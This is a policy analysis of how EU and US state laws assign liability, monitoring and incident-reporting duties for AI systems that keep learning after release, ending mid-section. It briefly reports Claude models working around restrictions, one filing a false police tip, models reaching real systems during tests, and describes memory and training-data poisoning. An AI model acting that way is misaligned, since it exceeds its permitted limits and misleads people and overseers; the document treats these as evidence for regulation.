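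New York could require large developers to report how their agents' capabilities have changed since release, and it would not need a new law to do so. The RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules, including additional reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency.

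California's regular review is less promising because its list of definitions does not include "deploy" or the undefined phrase "substantially modified". The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models, frontier developers and large frontier developers by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. An earlier Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), would have asked a state department to review the definitions. The law that passed requires the state's emergency management agency to report by January 2029 and include any changes it recommends.

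### Federal preemption in December 2026

Congress can preempt state laws, meaning replace or block them with federal law, but as of early December 2026 it has not preempted these three. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a federal statute could end some or all of its duties without California repealing the law.

Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reports that the White House has tried to stop state AI laws through an executive order, and describes a court fight over an AI law in Colorado. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025. It argues that no president or agency can erase these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Its argument is strong against an executive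 order alone, because preemption normally requires a statute or a rule authorized by one.

In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years. The draft would also write existing federal programs into law, as Kelley reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Democrats won control of Congress in November. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election, but thinks the new Congress could agree on a federal standard.

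In Illinois, a developer can meet its state duties by complying with a federal law if the state has designated that law as equivalent and it also requires independent audits. California and New York allow this only for reporting serious incidents.

The June draft would preempt state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The line between development and use would be hard to draw for systems that learn after release. Nightly retraining on user data is both development and use, while an agent's notes in a customer's office look much more like use. Depending on the final wording, states could lose their power over Case C, which their current laws cover fairly well, and keep it over Case B, which those laws mostly miss.

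## Who is responsible when use changes the system

The three state laws put their duties on the company that trained the model, even if a customer teaches an agent something dangerous. Responsibility takes two forms, which the law can assign to different people. Regulatory responsibility is the duty to test a system, document it and keep it within the rules, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Liability is the duty to pay for harm that has happened.

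### Becoming the provider

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties, and a deployer, which only uses the system, has fewer. Article 25 can turn a deployer into a provider. The amended text, on the European Commission's help site as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, applies to any distributor, importer, deployer or "other third-party" that does one of three things:

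- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider. Since July, this help has explicitly included technical documentation, known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in a chatbot's terms of use might be enough, although CERRE wants the Commission to clarify what form such a restriction must take.

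Article 25 works well when a customer takes over a finished system and alters it, but less well when the original company still runs the learning. Suppose an employer adds a promotion-scoring function to a recruitment tool on the vendor's servers and so becomes its provider. If the vendor keeps retraining the tool every night, the employer has the legal duty to keep it compliant while the vendor decides what it learns. The employer can ask for documents and access, but it can't undo an update unless its contract allows that. The vendor may not know about the employer's change, because CERRE finds no direct duty on a modifier to tell the original provider.

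### Does talking to a system modify it?

A recruiter who talks to a recruitment tool that learns from use may well change it. Her employer becomes the provider only if the employer made the change and the change is a substantial modification. A substantial modification is one that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the intended purpose.

Most conversations do not meet this test, because a vendor that sells a tool that learns from conversation will usually have planned for the changes conversations cause, within set limits. The case is harder when a conversation pushes the tool outside those limits, because Article 25 does not define what it means to "make" a modification.

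There is good reason to read the word narrowly. If causing a change were enough, an attacker who planted a false note in the tool's memory would become its provider, and the vendor that had failed to keep the attacker out would lose its duties for that system. It is more sensible to treat whoever designs and runs the learning mechanism as making the changes that ordinary use produces. The vendor would then remain the provider and would be responsible for reassessing the tool.

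The more deliberately an employer acts, the closer it comes to making the modification. A recruiter who mentions to the tool that short CVs are easier to read is only using it. An employer that trains the tool on 5,000 past hiring decisions is modifying it. A manager who saves a standing rule to mark down candidates with career breaks falls in between.

Under Article 26(4), in Osborne Clarke's text, employers that remain deployers must ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A vendor might argue that saved memories count only as input data. If that were right, its customers would have to check the memories they control.

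People who use an assistant for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers under Article 3(4), and Article 2(10) confirms that they do not have deployers' obligations. A freelance recruiter who uses the same assistant for paid work is a deployer. The phrase "other third-party" in Article 25 has no exception for personal use, so in theory it could cover a private person who altered a high-risk system, though it is hard to imagine an authority using it against someone who had only talked to the system.

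### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Compensation for injured people falls under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), not Article 25. The directive makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products that reach the EU market or go into service there after December 8, 2026, a date corrected in May from December 9. Older products stay under a law from 1985. EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to write the new rules into national law.

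The Directive treats software as a product. Under recital 13, this includes AI systems that people use online, and an AI Act provider counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so a saved note probably isn't one either, but the system that reads the note and acts on it is a product.

Only some kinds of harm create liability: death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for professional purposes, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. Financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination do not qualify by themselves, so needless refunds, leaked passwords and a recruitment tool that learns to favour one group are excluded.

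In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with some of these claims by making it easier to prove that someone's fault in developing or using AI had caused harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so claims based on fault still depend on each country's own law.

#### When learning makes a product defective

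A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Under Article 7(2)(c), courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

A product is not defective just because it learns, and the injured person still has to show that it was too dangerous. Under recital 31, a warning that the assistant "may change over time" would not be enough to make an unsafe assistant acceptable. A later improvement, such as Tuesday's safer model in Case C, does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

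#### Defects that appear after release

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This would be a powerful defence for makers of learning systems, since many of these systems' problems begin after release. Article 11(2) removes the defence if the defect is due to software, a lack of updates needed for safety, or a substantial modification, and the cause is within the manufacturer's control.

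Article 4(5) defines control broadly enough to include the ability to supply software updates, and recital 50 mentions machine-learning algorithms among the things for which a manufacturer should remain liable. A company that runs an assistant on its own servers can always update it, so it will rarely be able to use the defence.

Responsibility is less certain for a company that publishes a model's weights. The company cannot update a copy that a customer has downloaded and trained, but a manufacturer also has control if it authorises or consents to a modification, and a licence to fine-tune the model looks like consent. Recital 18 partly resolves this, because under it a manufacturer doesn't consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

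Manufacturers have another defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Recital 52 refers to knowledge during the whole period in which the manufacturer controlled the product. For a hosted assistant, that includes research published since its release. Shao et al. and Al-Tawaha et al. have shown that stored experience can weaken an agent's safety, so a company would struggle to argue that the general problem was unknowable. It might still argue that a particular defect was.

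#### Two clocks

An injured person has three years to sue, counted from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. This limitation period doesn't restart when the system learns.

Under the EU Product Liability Directive, the right to compensation normally expires ten years after a product reaches the market, or after 25 years for some injuries that are slow to appear. A substantially modified product gets a new ten-year period under Article 17(1)(b). Recital 40 applies this to modifications "due to the continuous learning of an AI system" and starts the new period when the modification is made.

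If a company releases a home-care assistant in March 2027, claims would expire in March 2037. If learning substantially modified the assistant in June 2031, claims over the modified version would expire in June 2041, so someone injured in 2039 could still sue. But if a change builds up gradually, the two sides will disagree about when it became substantial, and they may be unable to settle the date unless the company kept earlier versions.

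Where product-safety law defines substantial modification, the Directive uses that definition. Otherwise, Article 4(18) applies nearly the same test as the Blue Guide, the Commission's notice on product rules. The liability period for a high-risk system that learns within the limits its provider declared would therefore still run from its original release. Recital 39 treats a substantially modified product as new, so an assistant released in 2025 that changed enough through learning in 2027 might fall under the Directive instead of the 1985 law.

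#### Proving what the system had learned

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the person only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company can try to rebut this.

These rules are useful when the version that caused the harm no longer exists. A system retrained every night could go through hundreds of newer versions before a trial. A company can only disclose evidence it has, so one that keeps no old versions might avoid the penalty for refusing to disclose it. The injured person would then do better to rely on the rule on excessive difficulty.

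### Chatbot lawsuits in the United States

In the United States, people who say a chatbot harmed them mostly rely on state law, and several claims concern memory.

One user, Chesterton, claims in a lawsuit that her mental-health crisis was a foreseeable result of OpenAI's design choices, including persistent memory and flattering replies, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*. Her complaint also cites the April 2025 memory feature and its default setting. OpenAI expanded memory two weeks before the flattering GPT-4o update, so their effects may be hard to separate.

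OpenAI's defence in another case shows how it may answer such claims. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described earlier risk factors, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In a case about memory, a company could similarly dispute causation by arguing that the assistant had remembered a person's distress without causing it.

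Several courts have made early rulings:

- In May 2025, a federal judge let a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google proceed. The judge was not persuaded that a chatbot's output is speech, as Brittain (2025), in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*, reported.
- In April 2026, another federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a murder-suicide because of a similar case in state court (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).
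- The same month, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep one man's account locked for several weeks. His former girlfriend alleges that ChatGPT fuelled his delusions about her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

None of these rulings decides whether memory made a chatbot defective. The order about the account is still relevant to Case A because it cuts one user off from the assistant that had adapted to him without affecting other users' assistants.

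More decisions are likely. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that a California judge is planning how to handle the state-court cases and that lawyers expect about two dozen suits to grow to 50 or more.

#### The states' suits

State attorneys general have mainly used consumer-protection law. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, filed early in 2026, as the first state action against an AI chatbot. In June, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI under the state's law against deceptive and unfair practices. According to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, Florida alleges that OpenAI designed features to keep people engaged, including memory that was on by default.

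Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, alleging that it made ChatGPT overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more, and that it misled consumers about safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) mentions no allegation about memory. It reports that some of the states also want to restrict self-improving models unless developers can show that the models' goals match human values. Such an order could affect Case C, depending on its wording. OpenAI replied that it has parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users, and will work with experts to strengthen them.

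These suits depend partly on what a company tells its customers. A company may face a similar claim if it keeps calling its assistant safe based on tests done at release, even though it knows that use has since made the assistant less safe.

#### California's bar on blaming the AI

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. The governor signed the bill, AB 316, in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

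The ban matters for learning systems because "it learned that by itself" is an obvious excuse. But according to AGORA, defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A company can therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system learned, or that a customer taught it. Published experiments on learning agents make it harder to argue that the learning was unforeseeable. The law also applies to those who use AI, so an employer cannot blame the system's autonomy either.

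### One injury, taught in different ways

Suppose Marta works for a cleaning company in the EU and asks an AI system how to clean a chemical tank. At release, the system always told people to air the tank first. It now leaves out that step, and the fumes damage her lungs. The table shows nine ways the system could have learned to leave out the step.

| Who taught it | Case A: saved preferences | Case B: agent's notes | Case D: weights for her employer |
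|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | She asked it to stop repeating safety steps | She praised short procedures, and the agent made a note of it | She and hundreds of colleagues rated short procedures highly |
| Her employer | A manager saved a rule to keep answers under 50 words | Managers rewarded fast jobs, and the agent saved a faster procedure | The training data included past jobs that skipped the step |
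| An attacker | A web page tricked it into saving that the tank airs itself | A fake supplier's manual got into the notes | Fake job records got into the training data |

A provider that runs both the system and its learning is the manufacturer in all nine versions and cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after release. Marta has a strong argument that a system is defective if everyday use or a planted note can remove a vital safety step.

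Her part in teaching the system could reduce her compensation, but only if she was at fault. The provider has the best chance of showing fault in Case A, where she asked the assistant to leave out safety steps. Even there, she can reply that a company should expect people to tire of repeated warnings. In Case B she could not easily have known what the agent would learn from her praise, and in Case D her ratings were a tiny part of the data.

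If Marta's employer or an attacker taught the system, the provider remains fully liable to her under Article 13(1). Recital 55 gives the example of someone exploiting a security weakness. The provider can try to recover money from the employer under national law or their contract. Workplace-injury rules would govern Marta's claim against the employer.

The result can change if the employer runs the learning itself, for example by connecting the agent to its own note store in Case B or training downloaded weights on its own machines in Case D. If this substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control, and the employer then puts it into service, the employer counts as a manufacturer under Article 8(2). The original company could then argue that the defect arose later.

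The evidence also differs across the cases. Marta could probably read the saved preference in Case A, and a court could order disclosure of the notes in Case B. Nobody can read what the system learned in Case D from its weights, so she would depend much more on comparisons with the original version and on the rule for claims that are excessively difficult to prove.

A system that gives cleaning instructions is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so the provider could owe Marta compensation even though it never had to repeat a conformity assessment. If the injury happened in California, the provider could not argue in its defense that the system acted autonomously, but it could present evidence that her employer or an attacker taught the system the shortcut.

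### Should those who teach a system share responsibility?

The main argument for placing responsibility on the party that controls the learning mechanism is that it can prevent the most harm. It can choose what a system saves, test a copy, restore an earlier version and notice the same mistake among thousands of customers. Suppose 500 companies use an agent, and the provider could spend €1 million on a filter that blocks saved notes that remove safety steps. If the companies each had to build their own for €20,000, they would spend €10 million. Making the provider pay for injuries gives it a reason to build the filter.

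If responsibility depended on who taught the system, there could also be no one to hold responsible. When 2,000 users each supply a small part of the data behind a bad update, as could happen in Case C, probably none of them has been careless, and many won't know they are teaching the system. The provider chose to have the system learn from them and benefits from the result.

Sharing responsibility makes more sense when the dangerous lesson is local. The provider doesn't know what is in Marta's tank, and privacy rules or its contract may stop it from reading her employer's notes. CERRE adds that a company offering a general-purpose system to many customers may be unable to monitor every use. A supervisor who knows the site could review the agent's new notes in an hour a month. If the provider always bore the whole cost, an employer that rewarded dangerous shortcuts would have less reason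 to stop. The provider might also start reading customers' notes, or turn off learning for everyone.

Control of the learning can also be divided. A provider writes the code that determines what an agent can save, while an employer may decide who can edit its notes, whether a person approves new scripts and whose ratings count. The Directive's approach seems the better starting point, because an injured person should not have to work out who taught the system before claiming compensation. The manufacturer is better placed to find out and to recover a share of the compensation from anyone else responsible.

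Article 14 lets a manufacturer that has paid compensation pursue other businesses that are liable under the Directive, but an employer that only taught the system usually isn't one of them. The manufacturer therefore needs national law or a contract to recover money from the employer. A fair contract would let the employer inspect, edit and freeze what the system has learned, and would require the employer to pay a share if it ignored a dangerous lesson it could have seen. An employer without those powers is in much the same position as a private user, and there is little reason to make it pay for lessons it could not see or stop.

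## Monitoring and incident reports after release

A provider that monitors its system in use could catch a dangerous change early, whereas liability rules deal with harm that has already happened. It would then matter less that the release tests had gone out of date. The EU requires some providers to do this monitoring, and the EU and three US states also require reports of serious incidents. These duties work fairly well for harm that people can see, such as an injury, but much less well when a system slowly gains a dangerous skill that nobody has used yet.

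### Monitoring under EU law

The AI Act uses the term "post-market monitoring" for watching a system in use. Springlex's *Article 72* defines this as everything a provider does to "collect and review experience gained from the use" of its AI systems, in order to spot any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

Article 72, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. This analysis could help in the hospital example, where an update to one vendor's risk scores made another vendor's alarms less sensitive.

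Lawmakers considered AI systems that continue to "learn" after release. Recital 155, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, calls monitoring key to dealing promptly with the risks from these systems. Monitoring therefore complements the exemption for planned learning, because it should reveal when a system has changed in ways that were not planned.

The provider writes the monitoring plan itself. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template by February 2026, but the Digital Omnibus replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, this lets providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation. The change also lets the provider of a recruitment tool track accuracy every month without ever checking what the tool has stored.

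The Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 72 will probably have no systems to apply to until December 2, 2027, although the date for Article 72 itself did not change.

The Code of Practice already covers monitoring for the most capable general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text, lists suggested methods that include user feedback, rewards for finding flaws, searches of public forums and known malware, and logging that protects privacy. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable versions, and must not train on those evaluators' tests without permission. The limit on training matters in Case C because a model that retrains on its own safety tests could learn to pass them. But signatories don't have to give evaluators an agent's months of stored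 notes, because the access requirement covers versions of the model.

### Serious incidents and their deadlines

Monitoring is continuous, but a report to the authorities is due only after a serious incident. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

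The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives "malfunction" a broad meaning. It includes a system's failure to perform as described in its technical documentation, such as a significant drop in accuracy or unexpected behaviour. The harm can be indirect, as when a tool wrongly rates a patient as low-risk and a doctor then misses an illness. The malfunction must still lead to serious harm, so an unexpected change in behaviour is not reportable by itself.

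The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a deployer that cannot reach the provider within 24 hours must report the incident itself.

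The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets reporting deadlines for general-purpose models with systemic risk. California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, calls reportable events "critical safety incidents." New York requires reports within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and developers send them to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Polk.

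| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office if the same company made the system and its model, with some exceptions |
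| EU Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) | The same harms, expressly including mental health, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| California SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of weights; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police |
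| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours, from January 1, 2027 | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incidents, in a law that shares most of California's wording | Duty starts January 1, 2027 | The state |

These reporting deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, discovers it or, in New York, determines that it happened, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which describes the version of the law signed in December 2025. They do not run from when the system changes or the harm occurs, so a strict deadline does little if the company is slow to notice the incident.

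### OpenAI's response plan

OpenAI's framework for regulators summarises its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The company may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press or its own reviews of activity on and off its platform. Staff then decide whether the event counts as an incident and how severe it is. Response teams contain it, look for the root cause and work out how far it spread. OpenAI separately checks whether any law requires a report.

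OpenAI's plan defines incidents more broadly than the laws do, so the company's teams can investigate problems they would never have to report. This is useful for learning systems, whose early failures tend to be small. The summary doesn't mention memory or learning, though, and it has no step for comparing the system with the version OpenAI tested. Without that comparison, a team could fix one bad answer but leave the stored note that produced it.

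### What has to go right

For monitoring and incident reports to make up for an outdated assessment, five things have to happen:

- the change shows itself in something the system does;
- someone sees it;
- the provider traces it to what the system has learned;
- it meets a legal definition, so that the provider must act or report;
- an authority can do something about it.

The chain works only if all five steps succeed. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chain would work about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The real chances are unknown and differ a great deal among the four cases.

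#### The change shows itself

In Case C, millions of people use the same model, so even a rare fault appears quickly. A fault that affects one in 10,000 answers would occur about 100 times a day in a model that gives a million answers daily. In Case D, a customer whose version gives 200 answers a day would see the same fault about once every 50 days.

Case A has a different problem. An assistant that has become too agreeable with one user writes friendly, plausible replies, and each one can look normal.

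In Case B, the most worrying change may produce no bad output. An agent that has learned to find security flaws looks like a better agent. The danger becomes visible when someone asks for an attack, and by then monitoring can only limit the damage. Filters for dangerous requests would still help at that point, but they can't measure a skill that nobody has tried to use.

#### Someone sees it

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes actions Claude took on real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. But finding and reporting the tip took two months, a delay the police called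 "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

The case did not involve continual learning, but it is good evidence about detection. It happened in Anthropic's own evaluations and internal use, so the company did not depend on customers to send it records, and a false tip to the police is much easier to notice than a gradual change in tone. If a company took the same two months to notice an incident covered by SB 53, the 15-day deadline would allow it to report the incident to the state as late as 75 days after it happened. By the time the company noticed, a model that retrains nightly would have gone through about 60 newer versions, or nearly 290 at Cursor's fastest pace.

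Another set of incidents shows how much searching this can take. In July, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). The company scanned 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). Anthropic said Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, and the search might have been harder if it had.

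These searches succeeded, which counts in favour of monitoring, but they depended on complete records that a provider of a learning system often won't have. In Case B, a customer may keep its agent's notes on its own computers. In Case D, a customer that has downloaded a model's weights holds both the weights and the logs. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide and excludes police forces' sensitive operational data.

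Privacy also makes Case A harder. Users can delete memories, and should be able to, but doing so may remove the only evidence of why the assistant behaved as it did. If the provider read everyone's memories to look for problems, it would create a privacy problem. It could instead test volunteers' accounts or artificial ones, but that is closer to a new assessment than to monitoring.

#### The provider traces it to learning

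If a provider doesn't know that learning caused a problem, it will probably correct one output while other copies of the system keep learning the same thing. To check whether learning was the cause, the provider has to compare the system with its earlier state. In Cases A and B, it can run the same request with and without the stored information, but in Cases C and D it needs the old weights.

Running each version once is not enough, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the release version gave a dangerous answer 1% of the time and the current version does so 5% of the time. The provider would need about 150 runs of each version to detect this difference at two standard errors. Those runs take little compute, but they are possible only if the provider still has both versions.

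A learning system can destroy this evidence just by continuing to run. A recital in the Code warns more generally that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a signatory becomes aware of it. Signatories must therefore keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong, investigate root causes, and keep their documentation for at least five years. The Code doesn't explicitly require them to keep old weights or copies of a memory store.

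The AI Act has a stricter rule for high-risk systems. Under Article 73(6), a provider investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission lists software updates, changed configurations, modified logs and overwritten training data among the alterations to consider. On this reading, a provider should pause nightly retraining after an incident, or at least save a copy of the version involved. A provider could object that Article 73(6) covers only what it does as part of an investigation, not routine retraining. The final guidance could settle this.

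#### It meets a legal definition

A gradual gain in capability without harm is not a serious incident under the AI Act or a critical safety incident under SB 53. For example, an agent that can now write working cyberattacks, but hasn't been asked to, has not malfunctioned. SB 53's definition fits poorly with the law's purpose. The legislature found that incident reports will let the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" in frontier models and threaten the public. But three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and the fourth requires the model to deceive its developer.

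The Code comes closer because signatories must also take monitoring results into account when they decide whether to assess a model more deeply, and a material change in capability can require an updated Model Report. Signatories also consider near misses, which the Code defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A new skill that nobody has used is probably not even a near miss, so covering it still depends on the provider measuring it.

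The definitions differ in how much harm they require. Marta's damaged lungs could count as a serious incident under the Code if the cleaning assistant's model had systemic risk and played a part in the injury. In California, the same injury would fall far below SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people, so it could count only if it involved a loss of control or tampering with the weights. In Case A, the draft guidance includes serious psychological disease that keeps someone from significant daily activities. Deepening a user's delusions might therefore qualify if the assistant were high-risk, but giving bad business advice would not.

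The Commission's draft would require reports of fundamental rights breaches only when they interfere with those rights significantly and on a large scale, which creates a problem in Case D. A recruitment tool that is retrained nightly and disadvantages women at 500 employers would clearly qualify. But if each employer has its own version and 30 versions independently learn the same bias, each breach may look too small to report, and nobody is required to count them together.

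The provider may also try to blame the customer. The draft excludes harm from "wrong, unexpected use" but includes reasonably foreseeable misuse. A company that sells a product for its ability to learn from users can easily foresee that some of them will teach it badly.

#### An authority can act

European authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report under Article 73. The Omnibus gave the AI Office lead responsibility for most systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as an assistant from a frontier company. The Office can demand access to these systems, inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It can also order a company to keep the data and documents it needs, which is especially useful when learning would otherwise overwrite them.

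California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports and can pass them to lawmakers, the governor or other agencies. SB 53 does not give the office the power to order a developer to change or withdraw a model. The office will publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests.

Even a strong authority can do more in some cases than others. In Case C, it can have the provider restore an earlier version for everyone. In Case A, it can order the provider to switch memory off or remove a type of entry. In Case B, withdrawing the model might leave the dangerous notes on customers' computers, where another model could read them. In Case D, it can deal with the provider alone if the provider hosts all the versions, but it would have to find each customer that trained its own copy.

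### The comparison with medicines

Defenders of monitoring can compare AI systems to medicines. Regulators approve a drug after trials on perhaps a few thousand people, knowing that the trials will miss rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. After approval, regulators watch for rarer harms while millions of people take the drug. On this view, nobody should expect an AI company to prove in advance how its system will behave after a year of use. The European Commission has already drawn on medical regulation by basing its list of serious harms to health on guidance for medical devices.

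This is a good argument against requiring every risk to be settled before release, but drug monitoring relies on arrangements that AI monitoring mostly lacks. Doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect without proving that the drug caused it, and the reports go into shared databases that cover every company's products. Statisticians can then look for unusual patterns. If 3% of the reports on one drug mention liver damage, compared with 0.5% for all other drugs, that sixfold difference is a reason to investigate, even if no single doctor noticed anything strange. Regulators can compare the reports with prescription numbers and with how often the illness occurs anyway, and can order further studies.

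AI has few equivalents to the monitoring and incident reporting systems used in other industries. Developers hold most of the information about their own systems, and the people who see a chatbot's mistakes are rarely trained to recognise them. Researchers have also paid less attention to this stage than to others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews unsolved problems across the stages of managing AI risk, but leaves out monitoring and reporting to keep the paper manageable.

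A provider that hosts its AI system can log everything the system does, rerun a failure hundreds of times and restore an old version within hours, none of which is possible with a drug. These advantages are greatest in Case C, where the provider controls the logs, the versions and the training.

The more basic difference is that the drug itself stays the same. Reports from March and June concern the same substance at the same dose, so they can be combined. Reports on a nightly retrained model concern different versions, and in Cases A, B and D almost every report may concern a different copy. Antibiotics are a well-known exception in medicine, because they gradually stop working as bacteria adapt to them. Health services track this through laboratories that regularly test samples of bacteria against the drugs, rather than relying on reports from patients.

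## Ways to write duties that hold when systems keep learning

Rules could require someone to monitor AI systems for changes after release, as health services monitor antibiotic resistance. Existing laws and company frameworks already contain most of the provisions this would need.

The six model clauses below use "developer" without defining it. To exempt small companies that build on other people's models, a legislature could keep the compute and revenue thresholds that California, New York and Illinois use.

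### Regulate the system as people use it

> A developer must assess the system in the form people use, including its saved memories, notes and scripts, and any weights changed by use.

EU law comes closest to this. The AI Act regulates systems as well as models, and signatories to the Code of Practice must match their tests to the expected conditions of use. CERRE classifies the changes that can alter a high-risk system's risk. Many happen outside the model, such as new tools, revised standing instructions, reconfigured filters, weaker human oversight and a transfer of control from provider to customer. A clause that mentioned only weights and memory would not cover a company that loosened its output filter.

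The clause matters most for the assistant with memory (Case A) and the agent with notes and scripts (Case B), because their weights never change. It also covers each customer's separate weights in Case D. It adds less for nightly retraining (Case C), since most rules already treat a retrained model as something to assess.

Testers would need realistic stores, which contain private information, but they would not need many. If 2% of an agent's stores make it unsafe, a random sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Getting a random sample is harder, because people who volunteer their data may use the product differently from those who refuse.

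A developer could comply by testing an agent with a small, tidy memory store. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that safety violations rose as an agent's memory grew, so tests with a two-week-old store are poor evidence of how the agent will behave with a two-year-old one. The clause could require the sample to include the oldest and largest stores. A second clause would still have to specify when to test.

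### Make assessments expire

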